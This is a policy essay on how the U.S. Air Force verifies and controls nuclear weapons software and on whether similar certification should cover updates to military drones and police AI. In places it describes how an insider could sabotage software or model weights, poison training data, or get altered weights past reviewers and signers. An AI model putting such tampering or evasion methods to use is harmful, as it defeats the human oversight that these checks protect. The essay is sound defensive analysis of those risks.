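Public documents tie cross-check analysis closely to the Minuteman missile, though it is hard to tell from them when the first such analysis took place. Officials were concerned about the missile's safety early on. Air Force Systems Command's *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016), a redacted file of older papers, lists a July 1961 memorandum from the secretary of defense on Minuteman "Flexibility and Safety" and a report from the same month with a part on nuclear safety.

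By the early 1970s, the Air Force also had reason to worry about the software. *Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973) examined how the Minuteman III's ground and flight programs had developed since 1967. Brosius worked for Autonetics, the company that wrote the programs, and drew on engineers' files and interviews. He found that the company relied heavily on tests of the whole missile system, and described its testing of the programs themselves as "relatively unstructured, undisciplined". The programmers wrote in machine language for a computer with very little memory, which made it hard to divide the software into separate parts. They were also under considerable pressure to keep to the missile's schedule.

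Brosius examined 13 changes and problems in detail, some chosen for their significance, such as errors that the company's checks had missed. He judged that the process had generally met the needs of a highly successful weapon. His summary does not mention cross-check analysis, so it shows why an outside check would have been attractive but not how the Air Force came to adopt one. Still, a developer's admission that its own testing was weak is good evidence that self-checking was not enough.

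The best public figures on cost also come from Minuteman. In January 2021, the Air Force announced that it would buy cross-checks and technical evaluations for the Minuteman III from Northrop Grumman without a competition. HigherGov's *NSCCA/NSATE* (2021) reproduces the notice, which requires the verifier to assess, among other things, the absence of "intentional/unintentional sabotage". Peraton won the contract instead two months later. The contract runs for 18 years and is worth up to $360.4 million, according to Washington Technology's *Peraton awarded $360M ICBM software check contract* (2021).

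The award notice does not explain the change of company. But an earlier $99 million contract for Northrop to do such work until September 2020 listed the same two locations, in Utah and California, according to CBRNE Central. Some of the same people may therefore have continued the work.

Contract records in HigherGov's *FA820721D1001* show that the Air Force had committed roughly $54 million to $56 million by June 2026, or a little over $10 million a year. That total covers both kinds of independent check for one type of missile, so we can't use it to work out the cost of checking a single update. The records also show that Peraton was the only bidder and that the government believed only one company could do the work. Having a single supplier makes independence harder to enforce, because the Air Force would struggle to replace a verifier that had become too close to the developer.

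Few police departments could afford $10 million a year to check one product, but they might be able to share a single verification, because a company like Axon sends the same model to many agencies. Experts may be harder to find than money. If the Air Force could identify only one qualified company for a missile whose software it has studied for decades, verifiers who can search a new AI system for sabotage are likely to be scarcer.

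The contract records don't show how many defects verifiers found, how much sabotage they detected or how many people they employed. The only public hint about performance comes from an undated proposal by Analytic Design Laboratories. The company wrote that a cross-check had once covered an entire program, but that tight budgets had narrowed it to the changed code and its effects on older code. It added that verifiers had missed problems because they had not fully considered those effects. The company was selling a tool to fix this weakness, and it described no specific case. The 2022 manual addresses the issue by requiring the cross-check team to analyze every component that connects to the modified software.

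Outsiders therefore cannot judge how effective cross-check analysis is. The lack of any known unauthorized launch is weak evidence that it works, because the public does not know how often anyone has tried to sabotage the software, and many other safeguards would also have helped prevent a launch. The case for copying the method rests on its logic. A saboteur has to get hidden code past a reviewer who is looking for it, works for a different employer and uses tests the saboteur has not seen.

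The Air Force was rewriting the software manual as of June 4, 2025, according to *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (Catanach, 2025). Segura reported that one aim is to give program offices more flexibility, and the head of the weapons safety division told those offices that the team would help them comply "without slowing you down". The revision could affect any of the three checks, as well as the manual's limits on continuous delivery, which means releasing software often through a largely automated process. The August 2022 edition was still in circulation in July 2026, well after the new edition's planned publication date. If the new edition relaxes the checks, the public will have no figures on past defects with which to estimate what the Air Force is giving up.

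## Two-person control of codes, components and software delivery

The verifier finishes its work before the software reaches a bomber or missile. People then deliver and load the certified program, and for years afterwards technicians open, test and replace the computers that run it. A person left alone with the right equipment for a few minutes could undo the verifier's work. The Air Force's main protection against this is the two-person concept.

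In the nuclear rules, an operational code is a secret value that helps unlock a weapon or launch a missile. The word "code" in these rules usually doesn't mean computer code. A code component is any device, material, software or information that the National Security Agency designates as one, typically because operational codes pass through it. A critical component is a part that the Air Force designates for special control because tampering with it could help someone arm or launch a weapon, or send it to the wrong target. The two-person rules cover all of these, but only sometimes cover the source code that programmers write.

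### No-lone zones and two-person teams

A no-lone zone is any area where the two-person concept must be enforced because the area contains a nuclear weapon, a nuclear weapon system or a critical component. Units mark the zone at its inner entry points but put no signs outside, because those would help an intruder find it. Once a two-person team starts a task, it must maintain two-person control until authorized people relieve the team or the team has secured the item.

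The U.S. Air Force set five conditions for team members in 2013, and the U.S. Air Force's current surety instruction keeps them. Each member must:

1. hold a certification under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program;
2. know the nuclear surety requirements of the task;
3. be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure promptly;
4. have completed nuclear surety training;
5. be designated to perform the task.

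The training includes a class before the person starts nuclear work and another every 15 months. Each class ends in a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, with a pass mark of 80 percent.

Without the third condition, the others would achieve little. A technician could swap a missile's guidance computer for an altered one while a guard who knows nothing about electronics looked on. The Air Force therefore allows an unqualified visitor into a no-lone zone only for a specific task and only when escorted by a two-person team that could recognize a wrong act. The person controlling entry to the zone can't count as the second member of a team inside it. Team members who see something wrong must step in immediately.

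This condition would be hard to meet for a trained model, because an engineer watching a colleague load new weights can't tell what the weights will make the system do.

A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a protected item, even if they do nothing. "Opportunity" means having enough time and being physically close enough. Someone who steps into a lavatory inside the zone commits no violation if they can't reach anything important from there and the rest of the team knows where they are. Team members may also lose sight of each other briefly if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. Opportunity is a sensible test because investigators can usually establish who was where, but may never be able to prove that someone tampered with a circuit board.

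The Air Force also requires proof that a critical component is still sound after a security lapse. If a unit loses two-person control of a component, technicians must repeat the procedure that shows it works as certified. If a unit stores one improperly and the investigation can't positively rule out tampering, the component loses its certification.

The surety instruction allows three exceptions:

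- The safety rules for a particular weapon system may authorize one.
- An emergency may immediately threaten people's safety or the security of a weapon, system or component. A war-plan exercise does not count.
- During some maintenance at a launch control center, one qualified person may watch the entrance alone, provided that crews have removed every critical component and no individual knows both of the combinations that would open the door.

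The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), which also apply in wartime, prohibit using a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in an emergency.

The Air Force now claims less for two-person control than it did in 2013. The 2013 rule was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act" (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018, *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*). The current instruction aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer wording is more realistic, since a partner standing a few feet away may notice a wrong act only after it has happened.

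### Screening and dangerous knowledge

Two-person control offers little protection if one partner is competent but dishonest, drunk or under pressure from a foreign intelligence service. Everyone with physical access to nuclear weapons must therefore qualify under the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which keeps evaluating them because people can become less reliable after they are hired. Medical and dental clinics also have duties under the program, presumably because an illness or a new medication can affect someone's judgment.

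Some people start work with only an interim certification. Two of them are not allowed to form a team, and a pilot with interim certification is not allowed to fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. Because the pilot of a single-seat aircraft flies alone, the Air Force has to rely more heavily on screening the pilot.

The Air Force also bars some people from two-person teams because of what they know. For example, anyone who has seen the findings of an unauthorized launch study cannot serve on any team that could give access to a nuclear weapon. Neither can anyone with access to Sigma 14, the Department of Energy's category for information on how someone could deliberately detonate a nuclear weapon without authority.

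These people have done nothing wrong, and many of them must be among the most trusted in the program. But a partner can stop only the acts that look wrong, and someone who has studied secret ways around the safeguards might know of a step that would look harmless to an ordinary technician. Pairing two such experts would solve this problem, but it would also put two people who know how to defeat the safeguards next to a weapon.

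The missile rules also include a narrower, temporary ban on entering a launch facility. A computer at the missile wing calculates a check number for the memory of the guidance computer at each launch facility. The guidance computer later calculates the number too, and the unit verifies it. Anyone who has had access to the expected number may not enter that launch facility until the verification is complete. The U.S. Air Force does not explain why, but it is probably because someone who knew the number could alter the memory and make the computer report that number anyway. An AI developer could similarly keep people who know the expected results of an acceptance test away from the computers that run it.

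Anyone who has seen the current operational codes, or worked with the code-processing computers while they were preparing those codes, needs an escort to enter a launch facility or control center that contains the codes.

### Splitting secrets and sealing equipment

Two-person control can fail if the two people conspire. The Air Force reduces this risk for some components by dividing knowledge and handling of them among teams.

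Split knowledge means dividing the information in a complete critical component so that no individual or two-person team knows all of it. Split handling does the same for physical objects. If designers have deliberately divided a launch function between two or more components, no individual or team may have access to all of them. The missile rules apply this idea to codes, so no individual, code courier team or installation team may simultaneously have any combination of codes and coding devices that would reveal what they need to enable or launch a weapon. A corrupt pair would have to recruit someone from another team, which increases the chance that somebody reports them.

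Nobody can watch every component all the time, so the Air Force also uses tamper seals. A seal is usually too weak to stop anyone, but if someone opens or moves what it protects, it shows damage that is visible or that special equipment can detect. Its value depends on how hard it is to replace, because a person with a spare could open a panel, alter the equipment and seal it again. Seals therefore carry distinctive marks or serial numbers, and only two-person teams may install them. The people who store and account for unused seals must not install them. If someone finds a seal broken without explanation, the unit must keep control of the system, investigate, and check the system's integrity before sealing it again.

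A seal can't always replace two people. For example, a device needs two-person control if an operational code that nobody can overwrite passes through it. The Air Force doesn't give the reason, but a broken seal would reveal only that someone might already have copied the code, and by then it would be too late to keep it secret.

The rules for Minuteman crews let seals and locked containers replace some of the second officer's vigilance. Two officers must be on duty in a launch control center, but one may usually sleep. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act if someone has unlocked the container that holds the authentication materials, if a code may have been compromised, or if the seals on important equipment are broken or in doubt. Both must also stay awake when anyone else is in the room, unless that person is one of certain senior commanders, is the squadron's only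 visitor, has passed the reliability screening, doesn't know the current unlock codes and has never had access to the launch studies.

### How far the rules cover software

The U.S. Air Force has long treated some software as vulnerable to tampering in storage. Its *Critical Components* (1993) applied to any organization that operated, maintained, guarded or moved "critical components and certified software". Safety officials could designate hardware, software, storage media or code components as critical. Two-person control could then last from a component's production until its destruction, or for only part of that time.

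The 1993 rules required two-person control for critical components, and a certified program became one only if officials designated it. The U.S. Air Force kept this structure in 2020, when it merged the separate rules on critical components and tamper control into its surety instruction. Much nuclear critical software seems to fit the definition of a critical component, but the special controls apply only if it is formally designated.

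The missile safety rules go further, though it isn't clear how far. They apply the surety instruction and a U.S. Strategic Command document on code components to "all handling and storage" of critical components and certified software. But the surety instruction's storage and two-person rules refer to critical components and don't mention certified software separately. Certified software that hasn't been designated a critical component might therefore not need two-person control, unless the Strategic Command document requires it.

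The chapters of the U.S. Air Force's software manual on verification, delivery and general software requirements do not require two people to approve each change to the source code. Instead, the developer must keep the code in a secure system with the same kind of traceable records that a cross-check team keeps. All changed code must go through the same complete testing as original code, and the most dangerous software then goes to a cross-check.

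A lone programmer can therefore add a malicious line, and the Air Force relies on someone else to find it before it reaches a weapon. This is reasonable for source code because a change stays on record and does nothing until someone builds and installs the program, which gives the verifier time to find it. Tampering with a physical weapon can take effect immediately and leave no trace, so a second person has to be present while the work is done.

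The arrangement is weaker for changes that need only regression testing, because the developer can run those tests itself. If a saboteur hid something in code that looked unrelated to nuclear functions, the main outside check would be the Safety Center's decision that the change was unlikely to affect those functions. Requiring a second programmer to approve every change would strengthen the arrangement with little extra work. This would matter even more for AI that changes every few weeks, because a verifier would have much less time to find what one person had hidden.

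### Delivering and loading the program

The software manual requires the developer to protect critical software from accidental and deliberate changes when it is sent to the weapon by radio, or over any other channel outside the weapon system's immediate control. The developer must use encryption, digital signatures or something similar. To sign a file digitally, the sender uses a secret key to compute a value from the file's contents. The recipient uses a matching public key to check that the file came from someone who holds the secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

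The Safety Center prefers encryption with a method that the National Security Agency has approved. The choice of method matters because some forms of encryption hide a file's contents without revealing whether someone has altered it. The requirement for a protected channel does not apply if the weapon system stores the software in a way that makes corruption impossible and verifies it at every restart. A program office that uses neither approach may need a cross-check of every system that could modify the software.

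Developers can also deliver software on physical media. If they use a rewritable drive, they must use encryption, signatures or complex hashes to reveal tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it helps only if an attacker who changes the file can't also replace the fingerprint. If they use a write-once disc, they must record everything in a single session on unused media and then close the disc so that nobody can add to it. They must then compare the disc with the original using different software from the program that wrote it, because a faulty or corrupted writing program might fail to detect errors in its own copy.

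The protection also covers the tools used to build the program. Developers must obtain compilers in ways that prevent anyone from using them to insert malicious code. One method is the "blind buy", in which the seller doesn't know that the customer is working on a nuclear weapon and so can't single out the Air Force's copy for corruption.

When the software arrives, the weapon system must treat loading as failed until it receives confirmation of success. No program may run until the system has loaded and verified all of that program's instructions and files, and the software must report the result to the crew. If a cable comes loose or the loading program crashes, the missing confirmation counts as a failure, so the crew doesn't rely on a partly loaded program.

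The system must also use methods such as secure boot. When the computer starts, a small trusted component checks the first program before letting it run. That program can then check the next one, and so on. If the software detects an unauthorized change to its own instructions while running, it must return to a safe state and stop all critical signals.

This last rule suits a nuclear weapon, which can safely do nothing. A warship under attack still needs its defenses if a new model fails a check. It would need a trusted older version to fall back on, and the Navy would have to protect that version as carefully as the new one.

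If Minuteman crews receive indications of an unauthorized change to codes or keys, they must immediately send a command that halts remote data changes. The people who run a ship or a police fleet could have a similar power to stop an update they didn't expect.

Most of these measures protect a program only after someone has approved it. A person who controls the signing key can sign a malicious update, and every weapon or patrol car that trusts the key will accept it as genuine. For AI that receives updates over a network, the signing key may therefore deserve as much protection as the Air Force gives operational codes.

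### Three kinds of two-person control

People use "two-person control" for arrangements that stop quite different attacks. The two separate actions a crew must take before releasing a nuclear weapon are different from all the arrangements in the table. They control the weapon's use, not what software it runs.

| Control | What it requires | What it stops | What can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
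| Two people present | Both are there throughout the task, and each can recognize a wrong act | One person tampering with equipment or copying a secret | Two people conspiring, or an attack over a network |
| A divided secret | Each person holds only part of a key or code | One person using the whole secret, or a thief who steals one part | Key holders who sign a bad file in good faith |
| Two approvals in a software repository | A second person approves a change before it joins the official code | One programmer slipping in a change unseen | A flaw the reviewer misses, or a file that someone swaps later |

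Two-person integrity, a term from American communications security, belongs in the first row. It means storing and handling a cryptographic key so that no one can have access to it alone. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. Both may have access to the whole key.

Suppose a company wants to send a new model to a fleet of patrol cars. Two engineers approve the training code and the final weights in the company's repository. This makes it harder for one of them to hide a change, although the other may approve it without examining it. Two other employees each hold part of the signing key, so neither can issue an update alone. This protection is stronger if the signing scheme never assembles the whole key on one computer. If the company stores the key parts in special devices, it can also require two people to be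 present whenever someone sets up or repairs one.

An attacker could still replace the weights after approval but before signing. If both key holders sign whatever file appears on their screens, the second signature would add little, because both people would be relying on the same false information. Each key holder should therefore use a separate computer to compare the file's hash with the one the repository recorded at approval.

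## The case for certifying every update

Secure signing and delivery can ensure that a fleet runs only the approved version of its software, but they don't determine who should approve it. The strictest view is that an independent body should certify every update before it reaches AI that can use force. The U.S. Air Force argues for such a rule, but only for nuclear weapons, in an attachment it added to its software manual in August 2022.

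### Why the Air Force rejects continuous delivery

Continuous delivery can put a new version of software into use the same day, once it passes automated tests. The U.S. Air Force lets program offices develop software by any method that meets its requirements, but forbids them to use continuous delivery to send nuclear critical software to operational units.

Its main objection is that continuous delivery assumes three sets of tests are each good enough: the developer's tests during development, the automated tests the developer runs just before release, and any further checks the program office orders, such as flight tests. People who want the software fielded control all these tests. For nuclear critical software, the Air Force considers it contrary to Pentagon policy to assume that these tests are sufficient. Continuous delivery "would circumvent the independent Verification Organization"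 and the officials who oversee certification.

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, an American software company, supports this view. Russian intelligence officers broke into the system that built the company's Orion program and swapped in a malicious file during compilation. SolarWinds then signed the altered program and sent it out as a routine update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The company's source code still looked clean. An outside verifier who rebuilt Orion from that source, as a cross-check team does with nuclear software, would probably have noticed that the rebuilt program differed from the one SolarWinds sent out.

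The Air Force certifies each release as a whole because components that are safe alone can be unsafe together. That is also a reason against continuous delivery. According to the attachment, ordinary software can cause trouble through its connections with critical software, even if nobody has changed the critical code.

This argument is even stronger for a trained model, which usually has no separate components to examine. Suppose a developer retrains a ship's radar model to recognize a new drone. Training adjusts weights that the model also uses to recognize everything else, so the new version could be better at recognizing drones but worse at telling a small airplane from a missile. Tests that concentrated on drones might miss this. The Department of Defense (2025) accepts in a guidebook on testing AI that continuously refining a model requires ongoing evaluation.

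However, a certifier would face the same difficulty as the developer. Machine-learning systems often show "chaotic changes in response to small input variations", according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, which makes comprehensive testing very hard. An independent body would bring different tests and incentives, but it couldn't try every situation either.

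### Aviation, nuclear power and "minor" changes

The Air Force notes that other industries also use independent verification. American and European aviation regulators require it for aircraft, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it for safety-critical software in nuclear power plants. These examples suggest that independent verification can be worth the trouble even when no nuclear weapon is involved. A fault in an armed drone would usually kill fewer people than a fault in an airliner, but a fleet of drones could repeat the fault many times before anyone stopped them.

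Aviation often requires less independence from its checkers than the nuclear weapons program does. Under the main standard for airborne software, the independent checker can be a colleague of the person who wrote the code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lets manufacturers' employees approve some work on its behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a change can go unnoticed in such a system. During development, Boeing gave a flight-control function called MCAS much more power to push the airplane's nose down. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had been unaware of the change. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

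The 737 MAX also shows the risk of certifying only major updates. If the developer alone decides which updates are minor, nobody else may learn of a mistake until after an accident. The nuclear rules handle this better because the certifiers decide how much checking each reported change needs. Certifying every update to armed AI could work the same way. A spelling correction on a menu might take the certifier minutes, while a new targeting model might take weeks.

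### How close existing rules come

None of the main American or European rules on AI requires an independent body to certify every update to a system that can use force. These rules include the Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and the European Union's AI Act. A 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, covers federal agencies' own AI, and a few US states regulate police face recognition, with Virginia's law among the strictest on accuracy.

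| Rule | Who checks a changed system | Independent of the developer? | What triggers a new check | Is sabotage considered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09: testing | The military service that owns the weapon, under standards from the Pentagon's operational test office | Partly | Any change after initial operational testing | Yes, mainly by an enemy |
| Directive 3000.09: senior review | Three senior Pentagon officials | Yes, but they work for the department that wants the weapon | A substantial difference from the approved version | Yes, through cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures |
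| EU AI Act | Usually the company that provides the system | Usually not | A "substantial modification" | Yes, mainly by outsiders |
| M-25-21 | The federal agency that uses the AI | Yes, but not of the user | The agency's own monitoring | No separate search for it |
| Virginia's face recognition law | A federal standards agency, through accuracy tests | Yes | The yearly deadline | No |

### Changes to military AI

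Directive 3000.09 may soon change, or may already have changed. In a memorandum signed on June 5, 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The provisions described here come from the January 2023 text.

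That text requires testing after any change to an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that has completed its initial operational tests. Testers must confirm, using automated tools where feasible, that the change has not degraded critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states, such as a drone continuing to search for targets after it loses radio contact. The operational test office, DOT&E, could order separate tests of that state. If an update changes how the drone moves from one state to another, the whole system may need testing again.

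The directive already covers every change, but it only requires "appropriate" testing. The service that owns the weapon does the testing and monitors for changes that need more. DOT&E is independent of the services, but it evaluates only the weapons on its oversight list. Its capacity may also shrink, since the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

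The senior review is more like certification because the reviewers can refuse approval. It applies to autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before it reaches the field. They must also approve a modified version if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. An update that let an anti-tank drone attack people would presumably need a new review, but retraining the drone to recognize the same tanks in snow might not.

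Many armed systems do not need this review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets, and supervised systems that defend ships or bases against time-critical or saturation attacks by shooting down missiles, drones and other objects. Aegis probably falls within these exemptions, so new weights for its model would need testing but not senior officials' approval. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pointed to a lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which matters because a weapon's classification determines who must approve it.

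The closest military parallel to the nuclear verifier's secret tests is in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled systems. It requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set must include unfamiliar situations and should grow over time. Testers also get access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. They must consider data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data to make the model misbehave.

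These are good rules, but they leave three gaps. The program manager sets the criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding, and the manual provides no equivalent of the Safety Center to settle doubtful cases. The testers evaluate and report, but the manual gives them no power to block a release. Until test methods mature, the manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error), which cover much of the most capable AI now available.

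Directive 3000.09 goes further than most AI rules on sabotage. Its definition of "failure" includes enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain, and the senior officials must check that the weapon has protection against tampering. But neither the directive nor the testing manual requires anything like a cross-check analysis, in which an outside team assumes the developer may be dishonest.

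### Changes to police AI in Europe

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not govern an update to a European army's drones. However, it classifies some police AI as high-risk. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the provider must assess a high-risk system before putting it on the market and again after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

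The exception for planned changes is especially important for AI that keeps learning after release. A change that the provider specified in advance doesn't count as a substantial modification. A careful plan might let the provider retrain a model as long as its error rate stayed below a fixed limit. A vague plan could cover almost anything, and for most police uses the provider assesses its own system, including the plan.

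The act treats some biometric systems, such as face recognition, more strictly. The provider needs an outside assessment if it has not fully applied the official technical standards, or if those standards do not yet exist. When the system is for the police, a public authority carries out that assessment. The act also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter them, including by poisoning their training data, but it does not require anyone to look for sabotage by the provider's own staff.

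These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will take effect on December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) includes some law enforcement uses among these systems and gives a date of August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, some police AI will fall outside the high-risk category. A camera that only reads license plates does not clearly match any of the police uses the act lists, so an update like the one Axon sent to patrol cars might never need an assessment.

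### Who would certify an American police update

No federal agency licenses police AI, and in most of the United States nobody outside the vendor certifies updates to it. Axon itself decides when a new plate-recognition model is ready, and it turns the model on by default. Police departments can test the model, but few have the staff or data to do this properly. A city council may have approved the purchase of the cameras, but it is unlikely to review each version of their software.

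Federal agents work under somewhat tighter rules. Memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it for problems, including those caused by later changes. Many law enforcement uses count as high-impact. But the agency that wants the AI runs this process, and its chief AI officer can waive the requirements. The memorandum does not bind city or county police.

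Virginia comes closer to independent certification, though only for face recognition. Under its 2022 law, police may use only algorithms that have achieved a true positive rate of at least 98 percent in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and that perform similarly across demographic groups. Vendors must supply new independent results every year. But if a vendor updated its algorithm monthly, police could use a dozen versions before the next results were due. An accuracy test would also be a poor way to find sabotage, because a model altered to miss one person's face could still get an excellent score.

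Washington State requires agencies to publish a report naming the version of the face recognition service they use, but they only have to update the report every two years.

A state that wanted a certifier could build on existing testing programs. NIST already tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit, and the National Institute of Justice has long run a program in which independent laboratories test police body armor. Software that selects cars for officers to stop may not have passed any such outside test.

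### Who argues for certification

The clearest proposals concern the police. In 2020, the computer scientist Erik Learned-Miller and three colleagues, including Joy Buolamwini, called for a federal office, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, to regulate face recognition. Drug companies must show that a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose before they sell it, and the group wanted comparable controls on the riskier uses of face recognition. In *Policing Police Tech* (2022), Barry Friedman and three colleagues proposed a certification body that would evaluate whether a police technology works and how it affects civil rights. They suggested a voluntary scheme because legislators had done little to regulate these products. Vendors could stay out of it, although police departments could refuse to buy from those that did.

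Both proposals deal mainly with products rather than individual updates, but a product's certificate provides little assurance once the vendor has replaced the model inside it.

The closest thing to a push for outside checks on military AI comes from Congress. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defense bill, whose provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow a separate bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. These provisions would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association, and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, giving certifiers evidence about which kinds of update tend to go wrong. The same draft urges the Pentagon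 to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so its supporters do not seem to regard outside testing as a way to block their use.

Other critics want safeguards without asking for certification. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm during development, testing and fielding. According to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026), Gallego also asked how the rewritten directive would guard against the risks of autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an "inadequate response" to "serious ethical, legal, accountability, and security concerns", but the organization campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Many of the people most worried about these weapons would rather ban them than inspect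 their updates, which may partly explain why certification has few advocates.

### Whether certification freezes flaws in place

Certification can keep a bad version in service. Suppose a ship's certified model turns out to mistake a type of civilian helicopter for an attack drone. The developer has a fix within two days, but the crew cannot install it until the certifier approves it. To guard against slow correction, Directive 3000.09 requires the senior officials to verify, before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

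Supporters of certification can reply that a ban on installing the new version does not force the captain to keep using the old one. The captain could turn off the faulty function, require a person to identify every helicopter, or go back to an earlier certified version without the fault. The Air Force does something similar when it restricts a certified item without waiting for a replacement. This would work on a ship only if the designers included the off switch and the older version before the first certification, because adding them later would itself be an update.

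This reply doesn't work if every certified version has the fault and the ship cannot do without the function. The certifier would then need an emergency procedure, perhaps a one-day examination of a narrow fix followed by a full check within a month. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. This makes one identifiable person responsible, but the directive sets no expiry date for the waiver. An emergency approval for an update should lapse automatically unless the version passes the full check, or developers in a hurry will have an incentive to describe ordinary updates as urgent fixes.

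## The case for certifying only a fixed core

A certifier who examines every update delays every repair. Instead, an independent body could certify only a small core, the part of the weapon that permits or blocks the use of force. The developer could change everything else freely, as long as nothing outside the core could alter it or take over its functions. For example, a developer could correct a model that mistakes helicopters for attack drones and send out the new version the same day.

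The U.S. Air Force accepts this idea for nuclear weapons. The attachment that forbids continuous delivery of nuclear critical software also says that continuous delivery "may be acceptable" for the same weapon system's other software, if the program office separates the two properly. The attachment names no weapon that uses this arrangement. Still, if the Air Force would trust the separation on a nuclear bomber, the same approach deserves serious consideration for a drone.

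A fixed core also makes good use of scarce verifiers. Programmers can write it as ordinary source code with a few explicit rules, so a cross-check team can read it line by line, which no team can do with trained weights. The core seldom changes, so the team seldom has to repeat the work. A saboteur who slips malicious weights into a routine update also can't fire the weapon directly, because the weights can't issue the release command.

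### How the Air Force separates the core

Suppose a bomber runs a program that reports maintenance problems, and the program office wants to update that program every two weeks without recertifying the bomber. Under the attachment, the office should keep the nuclear critical software in its own memory. The two programs can run on different processors, or the operating system can enforce a strict partition between them. Separate processing units on the same chip are generally not enough, because they usually share memory.

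The nuclear software should also accept no data or commands from the maintenance program. The connection must be physically one-way, so the maintenance program can receive the weapon's status but can't send anything back. The nuclear software sends the status automatically, because even a request for it would be an input. A shared data bus doesn't qualify if something has to manage which device transmits on it, since a change to the outside software could then alter the connection itself.

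Critical signals may still have to pass through equipment outside the core on their way to the weapon. The weapon system should encrypt them, and the outside software must have no way to decrypt them. The maintenance program might then delay or lose a release signal, but it couldn't read or convincingly forge one.

The first release of such a system goes through the whole certification process, and so does any later change to the nuclear critical software. The independent verifier also reviews the design and the release process to establish that an update can't change the core or put unknown code into its memory. If the verifier and the Safety Center agree that the separation works, the center should let the program office make regular updates without certifying each one.

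Every update still has to go through automated regression tests in the release process. The tests focus on the connections between the core and the other software, and on hardware they share, such as a network controller. An office that finds the tests too slow should add resources rather than change the tests. The verifier checks the overall test process for each release of the core but doesn't have to review every later change to the tests. This saves time, but a careless or dishonest developer could weaken a test between reviews.

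The Safety Center can also order a technical evaluation or a cross-check of an unchanged core because changes elsewhere have accumulated. One update to the maintenance program might harmlessly add a little traffic to a shared network controller, but thirty such updates could delay a command to make the weapon safe. The attachment doesn't set a number of updates that triggers a recheck, so the center has to track software it no longer certifies.

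### Two actions to fire, one to cancel

Separation protects the core from other software, but the core also needs rules about when it may act. For nuclear weapons, the main rule requires two distinct human affirmations before launch or release. Authorizing the weapon's use can count as one of the two, unless the crew completed that step before the mission began.

One pilot may perform both actions, so the rule guards well against a slip of the hand but does little by itself to stop a pilot who intends to misuse the weapon.

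Cancelling takes only one action, which makes sense because a mistaken cancellation may make a mission fail, but a mistaken release can't be undone. After a cancellation, the software must return to the state it was in before the signal. It must also treat an unrecoverable failure as if a person had cancelled.

If the main processor crashed just after passing on the prearm signal, the crew's cancellation might never reach the weapon. The manual suggests putting a small device between the processor and the functions it controls. Its only job is to listen for a repeated "keep alive" message from the processor and disable all critical functions if the message stops for a set time. Engineers can easily show that such a simple device is safe, and they then have less to prove about the reliability of the operating system and other complicated software.

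The device protects against a processor that stops working. A processor running malicious code could keep sending the message, so the code still needs to be searched for sabotage.

### An armed drone with a certified core

In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to a combat drone in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A hypothetical drone of this general kind carries two missiles and hunts for mobile air-defense launchers. Its developer retrains the vision model every two weeks. The certified core contains weapon release, the boundaries of the permitted area, the recall function and the list of commanders who may give orders. Vision and navigation are outside the core.

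A strike might go as follows:

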